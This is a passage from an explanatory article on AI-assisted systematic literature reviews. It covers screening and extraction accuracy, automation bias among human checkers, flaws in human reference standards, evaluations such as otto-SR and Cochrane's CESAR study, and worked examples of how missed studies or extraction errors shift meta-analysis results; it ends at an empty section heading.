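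Published results vary widely, so it is hard to predict how many errors a reviewer will face. The two-year programme reports a median accuracy of 100% and a median completeness of 92%. A health-economics case study, *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, found a mean accuracy of 73%, and a quarter of the cost data were wrong. *Human versus artificial intelligence for data extraction in systematic literature reviews*, a review of research since January 2025, found accuracy as low as 37% in some regulatory and clinical trial tasks.

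Part of the variation comes from the fields themselves. In *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews*, five models were better at recognising that an article contained a type of data (average F1 scores of 0.72 to 0.80) than at filling in the details (0.61 to 0.67). An article on an epidemic may report the same quantity by age, place and severity, so the model must match each number to the right group. Results also vary with what counts as an error. Bianchi, Hirt and colleagues compared Elicit with people in *Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers* and found that the tool extracted more than the human in 29% of cases, though whether the extra detail is useful depends on the review.

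Detailed instructions can reduce the AI's errors before a reviewer sees its answers. In *EviStreams*, adding hints, rules and examples to field definitions improved the average score in 40 of 51 comparisons, usually by a little. On one complicated form about diagnostic tests, removing these additions reduced Claude's score from 0.72 to 0.25. Testing the definitions on a few articles takes little work compared with correcting the same misunderstanding in every study.

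### Screening suggestions and drafted synthesis

A suggestion to exclude a record is often harder to check than an extracted number. If the review covers people and the abstract describes a study in rats, the reviewer can confirm the exclusion from a single phrase. But if the AI suggests excluding the liquid-diet trial because its abstract reports no eligible outcome, the reviewer can't confirm from the abstract that the full article reports none, and has to judge what might be missing. Reading an abstract also takes little longer than checking a suggestion about it, so collaboration saves much less time per item in screening than in extraction.

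The available test of AI-assisted screening is tiny. In *Accelerating clinical evidence synthesis with large language models*, two participants each picked the ten most relevant records from sets of 100, and an AI system called TrialMind had ranked the records in some of the sets. Ranking raised recall by 71% in relative terms and reduced the time by 44%. The task also differs from real screening, in which a reviewer has no quota and should keep every relevant record.

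*Screenathon 2.0* (Bergmann, Azzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger exercise, but it measured feasibility rather than accuracy. In June 2025, experts from a European research project met in Italy to screen reviews about health data that patients record themselves, such as readings from fitness trackers. The search had found about 45,000 records on 11 disease topics. The organisers used priority screening and told participants to stop screening a topic after 50 irrelevant records in a row.

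The participants screened 5,842 records in two days. The final dataset has decisions on 6,950 records, 487 of them relevant, presumably because the organisers screened more afterwards. The stopping rule excluded the other 38,000 or so without anyone reading them, so the exercise combined collaboration with automation. Participants screened between 3 and 2,496 records each, so one person made about 43% of the decisions during the event.

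Checking the results took another six weeks, mostly because the organisers tried several methods. They corrected records assigned to the wrong disease, resolved conflicting decisions and screened each topic again. To find human mistakes with the software, they also had people reconsider excluded records until 20 in a row were irrelevant. Participants reported more trust in AI-assisted reviewing after the event, but a survey of trust doesn't measure how many relevant studies they found.

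AI-drafted synthesis is the hardest output to check. The sentence "most trials found fewer infections after weight loss" depends on every included trial, how the writer counts uncertain results and what the paragraph leaves out. A reviewer could verify each cited number and still miss a misleading conclusion. The epidemiology evaluation did not score its AI-written reports because that would have required reference reports built from the same data and a separate method for assessing the narrative.

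The two-year programme counted errors in nine AI-written summaries of results tables. All had fewer than two errors per study. The summary of the largest table, which covered 100 studies, had 0.2 errors per study, or about 20 in total. People rated all but one of the nine summaries good or medium, so a favourable impression helps little in deciding whether a draft needs correction.

### Why people miss errors in front of them

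Automation bias leads a reviewer to check too little, but even a reviewer who does check can be misled by anchoring, the pull of a first answer on later judgements. Suppose the review needs the number of infections within 90 days and the AI proposes the 30-day figure. The reviewer finds that figure in the article, is satisfied, and stops reading before the 90-day table. If the field had been empty, she would have had to look for the 90-day figure herself.

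Reviewers get less practice at finding errors when the AI is more accurate. In the worked example, the AI wrongly excludes 10 relevant records among 10,000. A reviewer reading 120 abstracts an hour would see one of these errors about every eight hours, and normally wouldn't find out if they missed it. Each hour without a noticed error gives the reviewer another reason to trust the AI's next suggestion.

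Experiments in other fields suggest that the effect can be large. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Radiologists at every level of experience graded about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, the least experienced graded 20% correctly and the most experienced 46%.

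A broader synthesis of older experiments, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), found a similar pattern. It pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, and the losses were concentrated in decision tasks. Most of the AI systems tested have little in common with today's language models, so the size of the average loss is mainly of historical interest.

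Newer AI and training for its users have not removed the problem. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors who had taken a course on using AI. The doctors worked through six written cases with advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning, while the other doctors scored 85%. Diagnosis resembles screening from an incomplete abstract, but it differs from data extraction, where a reviewer can look up the answer.

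Evidence from reviewers is weaker. In *Usable Is Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) asked 63 people, mostly students and researchers in software engineering, to try CoSLR for about 15 minutes. CoSLR uses GPT-4o to help plan a review, analyse papers and draft a report. It stops until the user approves the search strategy, the included papers and the final report, but each approval requires only a single confirmation.

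Afterwards, 22 of the 63 participants (35%) said they had high trust in the generated summaries and reports "without additional human checking". Another 22 were neutral and 19 had low trust. People who expected to save more time tended to report more trust, but the association was modest. Islam and colleagues caution that participants may have taken the question to mean checking beyond the required approvals. The study didn't measure the quality of the output or observe whether anyone checked it, so it shows that many users will say they trust the output after a short trial, but not that 35% would skip the checks. About 70% said they would prefer more opportunities to intervene manually, so some participants apparently wanted more control even though they trusted unchecked output.

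### How many errors must a reviewer catch?

In the worked example, the AI wrongly suggests excluding 10 of the 200 relevant records and correctly suggests keeping the other 190. Let c be the catch rate, the share of the 10 wrong exclusions that the reviewer overturns. Suppose she also wrongly rejects 2% of the 190 correct inclusions, or 3.8 records on average. The number of relevant studies she misses is then

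10(1 − c) + 3.8

| Catch rate (c) | Wrong exclusions she accepts | Correct inclusions she rejects | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3.8 | 13.8 |
| 0.38 | 6.2 | 3.8 | 10.0 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 3.8 | 8.8 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 3.8 | 3.8 |

Raising the catch rate from 0.5 to 0.9 saves four studies. At catch rates below 0.38, the review loses more relevant studies than if the AI decided alone, despite the 83 hours a person spends reading abstracts. Human arbitration with one human and one AI judge lost 3.8 studies when their errors were independent, and collaboration matches that only if the reviewer catches everything. With the correlation of 0.3 used earlier, arbitration lost 6.9 studies, and collaboration loses fewer at any catch rate above about 0.69.

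The human screener in the example would have a catch rate of 0.9 if she ignored the AI's suggestions and her errors were independent of the AI's. If their errors had a correlation of 0.3 because some abstracts mislead both, she would miss about half of the AI's wrong exclusions even if she never saw its answers. A catch rate of 0.5 therefore does not necessarily mean that she was careless. Automation bias would reduce the rate further.

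The assumption that she rejects only 2% of correct inclusions also matters. Working alone, she would reject 10%, or 19 of the 190, so the AI's suggestions keep about 15 studies from being wrongly rejected. But if she reached 2% by accepting the same share of the AI's inclusions and exclusions without thinking and judging the rest independently, that share would have to be 80%. She would then catch only 18% of the AI's wrong exclusions (0.9 × 0.2) and miss 12 studies in total, two more than the AI alone.

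To do better than the AI, a reviewer has to focus her own judgement on the records the AI gets wrong. She needs some clue to find them, such as a weak reason for exclusion or a quotation that doesn't support the decision. The quality of the evidence shown beside the AI's suggestion can therefore matter as much as her overall level of attention.

### What the remedies cost

Judging before seeing the AI's answer is the most direct protection against anchoring. The extra work depends on the task. In screening, the reviewer reads every abstract anyway, so the software only has to hide the AI's suggestion until she has recorded a decision. In the worked example, if her errors and the AI's were independent, she would disagree with it on about 959 records. Rechecking each one for 30 seconds would take eight hours, or about a tenth of the original reading time. She could still give in too easily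 on the second look, but the team could compare her first and final answers to see how often she did.

In data extraction, the same rule of judging before seeing the AI's answer removes most of the time saving. For the review *Acceptance and Commitment Therapy for Children, Adolescents, and Young Adults With Cancer*, two people extracted the data independently before comparing their answers with Claude Sonnet 4.5's. The comparison could reveal something they had missed without the AI influencing their first reading, but they still did all the work of conventional double extraction. Based on the times reported for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judging first would take at least 240 minutes per article instead of about 65. A team could judge first only for the few outcome values that enter the meta-analysis. *ARISMA* already calls for people to verify such values explicitly, and describes AI assistance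 as more defensible for descriptive fields.

The experimental evidence for this kind of remedy comes from outside evidence synthesis. Islam and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos on "cognitive forcing", or making people think before they can rely on an AI's answer. Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance, but participants liked those designs less than easier ones. A team that chooses software by how pleasant it is to use may therefore reject the better safeguard.

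Required quotations create much less work for the reviewer. They make invented or miscopied values easier to spot and reduce the time spent searching. But their benefit depends on the reviewer opening the source, and they help little with omissions, the most common error in the comparison by Gartlehner and colleagues. A stricter design would require the reviewer to mark the treatment group and time point in the article before accepting a number, and to search again before accepting "not reported" for an important outcome. Islam and colleagues suggest reserving such demanding checks for the stages where an undetected error would do the most harm. Their study did not compare different checks, so it is unknown how much these would increase the share of errors caught.

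Planted test errors measure the catch rate directly. Logs of human edits, which *ARISMA* also recommends, can't measure it because they don't show the errors that a reviewer overlooked. In screening, the team could take 20 records it knows are relevant, attach a plausible suggestion to exclude each one and mix them into the queue. Airport security services similarly project images of fake weapons onto scans of real bags.

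Twenty extra abstracts take only ten minutes to read. If the reviewer overturns 10 of the 20 suggestions, her true catch rate is probably between 27% and 73%. If she overturns 18, it is probably between 68% and 99%. Twenty abstracts are therefore enough to distinguish a serious problem from good checking, but not to measure the rate precisely. Preparing the abstracts takes more work than reading them, because a new review may have few known relevant records and someone has to write believable reasons for excluding them.

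The result could also be too optimistic. Studies that the team already knows about may be easier to recognise than those the AI misses. Twenty planted errors would triple the number of wrong exclusions in the queue, from 10 to 30, and reviewers who expect a test may read more carefully. In extraction, planted errors should include missing values and real numbers from the wrong treatment group, because obviously invented values are the easiest errors to catch. The team has to keep a list of every planted error and remove them all before analysing the data.

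## When the AI may be more accurate than the reviewers

Planted errors and forced second looks are worth the effort only if reviewers' corrections are usually right, which may not be the case. People make mistakes in screening and extraction, and some AI systems now make fewer. If a reviewer has the final word over a more accurate system, she will sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one, and the review could end up worse than if nobody had checked. On this argument, teams should give people less to decide instead of looking for ways to keep them attentive.

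The claim about people is the easiest to accept. Single reviewers miss studies, and *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI* (Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner, 2026) reports that around 15% of extracted data items contain errors, most of them minor. The claim about AI is harder to test because the answers that evaluators treat as correct usually come from the people whose accuracy is in question.

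### How human mistakes distort the AI's score

Suppose the reviewers in the worked example finish with a list of 200 studies. It contains 190 of the 200 relevant ones and 10 that don't meet the criteria. An evaluator then uses this list as the reference standard for two AIs. One makes no mistakes, and the other reproduces the reviewers' list exactly.

| | True recall | Measured recall | True precision | Measured precision |
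|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI that makes no mistakes | 100% | 95% | 100% | 95% |
| AI that copies the reviewers' list | 95% | 100% | 95% | 100% |

The flawless AI appears to have missed 10 studies because it correctly rejected 10 ineligible studies that the reviewers had included. It also appears to have wrongly included 10 studies because it found 10 relevant ones that the reviewers had missed. The AI that copied every human mistake gets a perfect score. This kind of evaluation can never show that an AI is more accurate than the reviewers who made the list.

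Mistakes in the reference standard can also make an AI look more accurate than it is. If the reviewers and the AI miss the same relevant study, that study isn't in the reference standard, so the evaluator doesn't count it against the AI.

Kuang and colleagues found 18 mistakes in their own human standard. *Evaluating AI-Assisted Systematic Literature Review*, by employees of Pfizer and Elicit, treats the published decisions of Cochrane reviews as correct. Those decisions are probably better than most, but this design can't identify cases where the AI was right and the Cochrane reviewers were wrong.

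### Rechecking only the disagreements

An obvious way to fix mistakes in the human standard is to have someone recheck it wherever the AI disagrees. This corrects some of the mistakes but misses every one that the AI also made.

Suppose the original reviewers and an AI each answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions and each get 40 wrong, including the same 15. They disagree on 50 questions, and each side is right on 25. A perfect adjudicator rechecks those 50 and corrects the reviewers' 25 mistakes. The 15 shared mistakes stay in the reference standard as correct answers, so the AI's accuracy appears to be 97.5% when it is 96%.

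The original reviewers get the same undeserved credit, so comparing them with the AI is still fair. The comparison becomes unfair when the evaluator brings in a new reviewer. If she also makes 40 mistakes, but on different questions from the others, she loses 15 more marks for being right where the AI and the original reviewers were both wrong.

| | True errors | Errors against the original answers | Errors after a perfect recheck | Errors after a recheck swayed by the AI |
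|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 40 | 50 | 25 | 20 |
| Original reviewers | 40 | 0 | 25 | 30 |
| New reviewer | 40 | 80 | 55 | 60 |

In the last column, the adjudicator has read the AI's reasons and wrongly sided with it on five of the 25 questions that the original reviewers had got right. The AI now appears to be the most accurate of the three, although all are equally accurate.

Hiding the source of each answer from the adjudicator reduces this second problem. To estimate the number of shared mistakes, the adjudicator also has to recheck a random sample of the agreed answers. Here, a sample of 200 would contain about three errors.

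### Groups of small models against a human standard

*Beyond human gold standards* (Courvoisier, Buitrago-Garcia and colleagues, 2025) used AI models to help correct a human reference standard for 1,020 abstracts of rheumatology trials. Two people had independently judged whether each trial tested a drug and extracted the total number of randomised patients, with a third settling their disagreements. Eight small open models then did the same tasks. Where at least four models agreed on an answer that differed from the human one, a fourth reviewer rechecked it with access to the models' reasons.

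The arbitrator upheld 38 of the 88 challenges about drugs and 18 of the 45 about patient numbers. Measured against the revised answers, the original human answers were about 96% accurate for drugs and 98% for patient numbers. Even a flawless AI would therefore have scored about 96% against the original answers on the drug task.

Courvoisier and colleagues propose a framework that accepts an answer when enough models give it and leaves the other abstracts to people. This is human arbitration with several AI judges and a less strict rule than unanimity. The table shows the results for the drug task, with medians over all possible groups of models.

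| Who answers | Share of abstracts answered | Accuracy on those abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| One human reviewer | 100% | 89.4% |
| Two reviewers and an adjudicator | 100% | 96.3% |
| Best single large model (Llama 3.3 70B) | 100% | 94.7% |
| Three of four small models agree | 91.8% | 96.2% |
| Four of five small models agree | 86.6% | 97.8% |
| Three of three small models agree | 76.1% | 98.2% |

The paper concludes that several groups of models were more accurate than the human standard, but the comparison is uneven. Each group's accuracy is measured only on the abstracts where enough of its models agreed, while human accuracy is measured on all 1,020, including the hard ones. People could also withhold an answer when they disagree. Two reviewers who were each right 89.4% of the time and made mistakes independently would agree on 81% of the abstracts and be right on 98.6% of those, slightly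 better than three unanimous models. Real reviewers' errors are probably correlated, so they would do somewhat worse. Still, much of the framework's advantage comes from leaving out the hard abstracts.

The recheck may also have favoured the models, since the fourth reviewer read the models' reasons and did not recheck the agreed answers. Of the 38 changes on the drug task, 37 were from "drug" to "non-drug". Slips would probably have gone in both directions, so many of these cases look like disagreements about what counts as a drug.

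The evidence on patient numbers is stronger, because there is usually one right answer. Some abstracts give only the size of each treatment group, so the reader has to add them up. Single reviewers' accuracy was 23 percentage points lower on these abstracts, while the models' was only 3 to 6 points lower. The adjudicator caught most, but not all, of the human mistakes. The models were small ones from 2024, and current models are far stronger, so AI can almost certainly beat a single reviewer at this kind of task.

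### otto-SR and the automated review

The boldest claims that AI outperforms human reviewers concern otto-SR, a system of language models developed by Christian Cao's team at the University of Toronto. The first preprint, *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (Cao et al., 2025), presented it as a complete workflow from search to analysis. According to UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*, it used GPT-4.1 for screening and o3-mini for data extraction, and much better models have since replaced both.

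A revised version of *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* focuses on screening, data extraction and risk of bias. The developers compared otto-SR with graduate-level human researchers on the first two tasks.

| Test | Material | otto-SR | Human researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening, recall | 32,357 records from 5 reviews | 96.7% | 81.7% |
| Screening, specificity | The same records | 97.9% | 98.1% |
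| Data extraction, accuracy | 4,495 values from 7 reviews | 93.1% | 79.7% |

otto-SR assessed the risk of bias in 345 studies. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, its agreement with the reference standard was at least 0.95 for two of the usual assessment tools and 0.74 for the tool used with diagnostic studies.

The human researchers' recall of 81.7% is surprisingly low. In the randomised trial on Cochrane Crowd, single reviewers reached 86.6% and pairs 97.5%. The reviews were different, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the size of otto-SR's lead clearly depends on which humans it is compared with. A 2026 conference abstract by Cao describes the human comparison group for otto-SR as a traditional dual human workflow, which makes the low figure harder to explain.

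The reference standard for screening was the original reviews' decisions after full-text reading, so otto-SR and the human researchers both lost marks when they correctly disagreed with those decisions. For extraction and risk of bias, blinded adjudicators re-examined the original reviews' answers, which guards against persuasive AI explanations swaying them. If the adjudicators looked only at disagreements, however, the human researchers could lose marks for being right, like the new reviewer above.

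In the last test, the developers reran and updated 12 Cochrane reviews, with 146,276 records. Otto-SR found 114 eligible studies and the original authors found 64. It wrongly excluded no studies in at least half of the reviews. Cao's conference abstract says the work took two days, equates this to about 12 years of human work and calls the performance "superhuman". Some of the 50 extra studies may have appeared after the original searches, in which case the original authors didn't overlook them.

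Two reviewers also examined every discrepancy, and the meta-analyses used otto-SR's screening and extraction only after people had verified them. This is human arbitration, because otto-SR and the published review supplied two sets of judgments and people examined the differences. The test shows that otto-SR with two human checkers can improve on a published Cochrane review, but it doesn't show how otto-SR would have done without them. Other researchers can't easily find out because, according to UBC Wiki, otto-SR had not been released to the public as of 2026.

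### When the final human word does harm

Suppose an AI is more accurate than the reviewer. In the worked example, the AI keeps 9.5% of relevant records that the human rejects (0.95 × 0.10), and the reverse happens for 4.5%. The AI is therefore right in about two-thirds of their disagreements over relevant records. If the reviewer always overrode the AI, the number of relevant studies missed would rise from 10 to 20.

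An arbiter who judges the disputed records afresh does much better, because she is right on 90% of the relevant ones. That is how human arbitration cut the losses to 3.8 studies even though both people were less accurate than the AI. But this stops working once the AI is accurate enough. If the AI misses a share a of the relevant records, the first reviewer h and the arbiter m, all independently, then arbitration misses

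ha + m(h + a − 2ha)

The first term is the share that both judges miss, and the bracket is the share on which they disagree. With h and m at 0.10, the whole expression exceeds a when a is below about 1.2%, so the two people add more misses than they correct once the AI's recall passes about 98.8%. If the first reviewer's errors correlate at 0.3 with the AI's, the threshold is about 97.4%.

| AI recall | Studies missed by the AI alone | Missed with arbitration, independent errors | Missed with arbitration, φ = 0.3 |
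|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10.0 | 3.8 | 6.9 |
| 96.7% (otto-SR's measured figure) | 6.6 | 3.2 | 5.8 |
| 98% | 4.0 | 2.7 | 4.7 |
| 99% | 2.0 | 2.4 | 3.8 |

In the bottom row, the two people lose more relevant studies than they recover. So the last step of the argument is correct, but only if the AI reaches a recall that few published tests have shown and the people are as fallible as those in the example.

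The harm comes entirely from the arbiter's power to reject records. If one vote is enough to keep a record, recall cannot fall below the AI's own. A team with a very accurate AI therefore has good reason to stop its reviewers from excluding records the AI kept, even though this leaves more full texts to read. Letting reviewers add back records the AI excluded does not lower recall, but it may not be worth 83 hours of reading when the AI missed only two.

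### Reasons to keep people involved

A high average can hide poor results in some reviews, as with the screening feature that Covidence withheld. In the two-year programme described in *Will generative AI help solve systematic literature reviews?*, recall at the abstract stage ranged from 89% to 98% and specificity from 68% to 89%. At the full-text stage, recall was at least 99%, but specificity was between 6% and 22%. At 6% specificity, an AI rejects only 6 of every 100 ineligible articles, so its high recall comes mostly from keeping nearly everything. Recall varied even more between reviews for the newer models that Huotala and colleagues tested.

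An AI might have a recall of 99% in nine reviews out of ten and 66% in the tenth. Its average recall of 95.7% is higher than the human screener's in the worked example, but in the tenth review it misses 68 of the 200 relevant studies, and the team doesn't know in advance which kind of review it has. If a careful auditor rereads 500 random exclusions from that review, there is a 98% chance that at least one of the 68 will be among them. The same audit will usually find nothing in the other nine reviews, but it would still be worth doing, even though the AI is better than the auditor on average. Human accuracy also varies widely, which is a reason to check people's work too.

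Different models also make the same errors. When at least four of the eight small models challenged the human answer about a drug, the fourth reviewer rejected 50 of the 88 challenges, so several models often gave the same wrong answer. *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?* (2025) tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok-3 and GPT-4o mini, which newer models have since overtaken, on extracting data from randomised trials. All three were precise but left out key information.

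Shared errors matter more if most teams come to use the same few models. Two teams reviewing the same topic now tend to overlook different studies, so each can find what the other missed. If both rely on one model that tends to omit non-significant results, the second review will repeat the first one's omissions. Even if each team reasonably chooses the more accurate AI, reviews could become less able to correct one another. No study seems to have measured the size of this effect.

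Another reply, which follows from Frederickson's distinction between verification and judgement, is that an AI can be more accurate than a reviewer only where there is a right answer. If a team wants vitamin supplements to count as drugs, a model that classifies them as non-drugs is wrong for that review, no matter how many other models agree with it.

This reply is strong for borderline records but applies to little else. The number of patients in a trial, for example, is not a matter of judgement. And once a team has written down its rule on supplements, an AI may well apply it more consistently than tired reviewers do. In slides published by the National Academies, the makers of Laser AI, a commercial review tool, similarly say that automation works only when the task is well specified, and they don't present their tool as a fully automated reviewer.

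Finally, review authors remain accountable for an AI's decisions, because software can't answer a reader's criticism or vouch for a correction. A joint position statement from four review organisations, Flemyng and colleagues (2025), calls for human oversight of any AI used in evidence synthesis. But authors can be responsible for decisions they don't make themselves, as they already are for the records a search filter removes before anyone reads them. To take the same responsibility for an AI, they need evidence that it works on reviews like theirs and some way of noticing when it fails. That is a good reason to test and audit the AI, but it doesn't settle whether a person should be able to overrule it on every item.

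### Cochrane's platform study

Much of this dispute depends on how the same tools perform with and without people in real reviews. Cochrane has set up a study called CESAR to find out. In a 2022 survey that Tahmasebi and colleagues cite, 89% of respondents had used an automation tool for reviews, and the main barrier to further use was not knowing how well a tool performed.

*Cochrane evaluation of (semi-)automated review methods* (CESAR), a protocol by Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues (2026), borrows the design of an adaptive platform trial. In medicine, such a trial tests several treatments at once against a shared control group, and researchers can add or drop treatments without starting again. CESAR tests AI tools for abstract screening, full-text screening and data extraction, and its control is two trained people doing the same tasks independently.

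Gartlehner, in a presentation titled *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods*, gives more detail. Author teams will complete the tasks in 10 to 15 updates of Cochrane reviews in three ways: conventionally, with a semi-automated process and with a fully automated one. The researchers allocate the tools by block randomisation, which keeps the groups balanced in size. They chose Laser AI and Nested Knowledge from 48 submissions, and five more tools are in reserve. (RTI International, one of Gartlehner's institutions, invested in Nested Knowledge in 2024. He declares no personal relationship with either company.)

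The researchers will measure accuracy, ease of use and the time from starting a task to having a verified result. They will repeat each fully automated task ten times in one day to see whether recall varies between runs. They will grade extraction errors by severity and trace their effects on the meta-analyses and on ratings of how certain the evidence is. Gartlehner says in *What makes Cochrane's new AI study innovative?* that nobody has yet quantified how such errors affect a review's findings.

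At each interim analysis, the researchers drop a tool if its estimate crosses one limit or the upper end of its 95% interval crosses another.

| Measure | Drop if the estimate is | Drop if the upper end is |
|---|---|---|
| Screening recall | below 80% | below 95% |
| Full-text specificity | below 50% | below 60% |
| Extraction recall | below 90% | below 98% |
| Major extraction errors | above 3% | above 2.5% |
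| Usability score, out of 100 | below 57 | below 75 |

There is no agreed standard for "good enough", so the team based the recall limits for screening and extraction on a survey of what people in the field expect. The recall rules exclude clearly poor tools, but passing them does not prove that a tool is safe. A tool that found 80 of 100 relevant studies would be excluded because the upper end of its interval is about 87%, while one that found 8 of 10 would be kept because the small sample raises the upper end to 97%.

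The limits on major errors are much stricter if the researchers apply them as written. In the earlier study by Gartlehner and colleagues, major errors made up 2.5% of the data with AI assistance and 2.7% without. Both processes would have failed, because the upper end of an interval is always above the estimate.

The comparison between the semi-automated and fully automated arms is most relevant to the argument for reducing the human role, because it can show whether people improve or worsen a tool's answers. The comparison with the human-only arm is harder to interpret, because if the researchers treat that arm's answers as correct, no tool can be more accurate. They therefore need another way to decide which answer is right when the two differ. The sample is also small, and Gartlehner describes the planned analysis as exploratory and descriptive.

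The University for Continuing Education Krems lists the project as running from 5 March to 30 November 2026. In September, Cochrane (2026) expected findings later that year, but no interim results appear to be public as of early December.

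## How mistakes change a review's conclusions

The CESAR researchers plan to examine how extraction errors affect the results of the finished meta-analyses, because the number of errors is a poor measure of the harm they do. One wrong number from an influential trial can reverse a review's conclusion, yet a review can still reach the right conclusion after missing several studies.

### Four mistakes in a small meta-analysis

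Suppose the review of weight loss before joint replacement includes five trials that measured length of hospital stay. The numbers in this example are invented. Each trial reports how many days earlier, on average, patients who lost weight went home, along with a standard error, which measures the uncertainty of that figure. Inverse-variance weighting gives each trial a weight of 1 divided by its squared standard error, so more precise trials count for more.

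| Trial | Patients | Days saved | Standard error | Weight | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,250 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 25 | 59% |
| B | 312 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 6.25 | 15% |
| C | 312 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 6.25 | 15% |
| D | 200 | −0.1 | 0.5 | 4 | 9% |
| E | 50 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1 | 2% |

The pooled estimate is the weighted average:

(25 × 0.5 + 6.25 × 0.3 + 6.25 × 0.2 − 4 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.8) / 42.5 = 0.38 days

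Its standard error is 1/√42.5, or 0.15, which gives a 95% interval from 0.08 to 0.68. The interval excludes zero, so the team concludes that losing weight shortens the stay.

| What goes wrong | Pooled saving in days | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.38 | 0.08 to 0.68 |
| The team misses trial E | 0.37 | 0.06 to 0.67 |
| The team misses trial A | 0.20 | −0.27 to 0.67 |
| The extractor reverses the sign of trial A | −0.21 | −0.51 to 0.09 |
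| The extractor enters trial E's standard errors as standard deviations | 0.53 | 0.29 to 0.77 |
| The extractor records trial A as a hip trial instead of a knee trial | 0.38 | 0.08 to 0.68 |

Missing the small trial (E) barely changes the result, but missing the large one (A) leaves the team unable to say whether weight loss helps. Removing a trial with weight w and result x moves the average by w(m − x)/(W − w), where W is the total weight and m is the average before removal. The average falls by 0.01 days without trial E and by 0.18 days without trial A. The interval also widens, by 1% without E and by 56% without A. Even if trial A's result had equalled the average, the interval without it would have included zero, running from −0.09 to 0.85.

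A reversed sign, which can happen when an extractor swaps the two groups, distorts the estimate more than an omission does because the wrong result keeps its full weight. Reversing the sign in trial A moves the estimate by 0.59 days, while doing so in trial E moves it by only 0.04 days.

But a small trial can still distort the result. Trial E has 25 patients in each group, so the standard error of a group's average is a fifth of the standard deviation. If the extractor enters the standard error as the standard deviation, the software calculates a standard error of 0.2 for the trial instead of 1.0 and gives it a weight of 25 instead of 1. The trial's 50 patients then count as much as 1,250 would.

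Recording the wrong joint for trial A doesn't affect the overall estimate, but it matters if the team analyses hips and knees separately. Suppose A and E are the knee trials. The correct savings are 0.51 days for knees (interval 0.13 to 0.90) and 0.17 for hips (−0.32 to 0.65). With A in the wrong group, the hip estimate becomes 0.37 (0.06 to 0.67), and the knee estimate comes from trial E alone. The team would attribute to hip patients a benefit that researchers found in knee patients. A wrong country or average age matters in this way only if someone uses that field to group or interpret the trials. *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?* proposes sorting data types into three tiers by how difficult and risky they are to extract.

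If a screening process has 95% recall and misses studies at random, it has a 23% chance of missing at least one of these five trials. The chance that it misses trial A is only 5%, and missing any combination of the other four leaves the interval above zero, so most omissions here would not change the conclusion.

Many meta-analyses instead use a random-effects model, which allows the true effect to differ between trials. This makes their weights more equal, so missing a small trial matters more. If the true savings varied between trials with a standard deviation of half a day, trial A's share would fall from 59% to 31% and trial E's would rise from 2% to 7%.

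### What happens when reviews miss studies

The best evidence on the effect of missed studies comes from research on search shortcuts. In *Rapid reviews may produce different results to systematic reviews*, Marshall, Marshall and colleagues (2019) recalculated the main meta-analyses from 2,512 Cochrane reviews, leaving out the studies that a given shortcut would miss. They measured the change in the pooled odds ratio, which compares the odds of an event in the two groups.

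| Shortcut | Studies kept | Odds ratio changes by under 5% | Odds ratio changes by 30% or more | No usable data left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search PubMed only | 89% | 81% | 5% | 4% |
| Search the last 20 years | 77% | 71% | 7% | 11% |
| Leave out trials with under 50 people | 77% | 68% | 7% | 10% |
| Search the last 7 years | 34% | 27% | 16% | 40% |
| Use only the largest trial | 16% | 34% | 34% | 2% |

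(The last three columns give shares of the 2,512 meta-analyses.)

Using only the largest trial kept less than half as many studies as limiting the search to the last seven years, but it left more results practically unchanged, partly because the date limit often removed every trial. Marshall and colleagues also cite an analysis of 200 meta-analyses in which the most precise trial matched the pooled result on statistical significance 81% of the time.

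Searching only PubMed, a free database of medical research, was the safest shortcut. It missed about one study in nine and changed statistical significance in 6.5% of the meta-analyses. In about 10%, it either changed the odds ratio by more than 20% or left no data. The median meta-analysis had only four studies, so missing even one could change the result.

The simulation assumed that a PubMed search would find every study in PubMed. In *Abbreviated and comprehensive literature searches led to identical or very similar effect estimates*, Ewald, Klerings and colleagues (2020) reran the actual searches, using 14 abbreviated versions for each of 47 Cochrane reviews. Depending on the version, 34–79% of the meta-analyses gave identical results, while 6–13% either reversed direction or could no longer produce an estimate. Half of the estimates didn't change at all, and three-quarters changed by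 a factor of 1.07 or less.

The agreement on statistical significance is less reassuring than it looks, because only 13 of the 47 original results were significant, and removing trials from an inconclusive meta-analysis usually leaves it inconclusive. Marshall and colleagues likewise found that when significance changed, it was usually lost.

Pooled numbers are only part of a review's conclusions. *Abbreviated literature searches were viable alternatives to comprehensive searches* (Nussbaumer-Streit, Klerings and colleagues, 2018) examined how the same 14 kinds of search affected the conclusions of 60 Cochrane reviews. According to Marshall and colleagues' summary, conclusions were likely to change in 8–27% of cases, depending on the search.

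None of these studies included screening mistakes. *Combining abbreviated literature searches with single-reviewer screening* did, but it covered only three topics. It compared three rapid reviews of each topic with the matching Cochrane review to assess whether the Cochrane authors would have reached the same conclusion. They would have for seven of the nine rapid reviews. The other two, both on the public health topic, found too little information to support any conclusion.

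### Extraction errors in published meta-analyses

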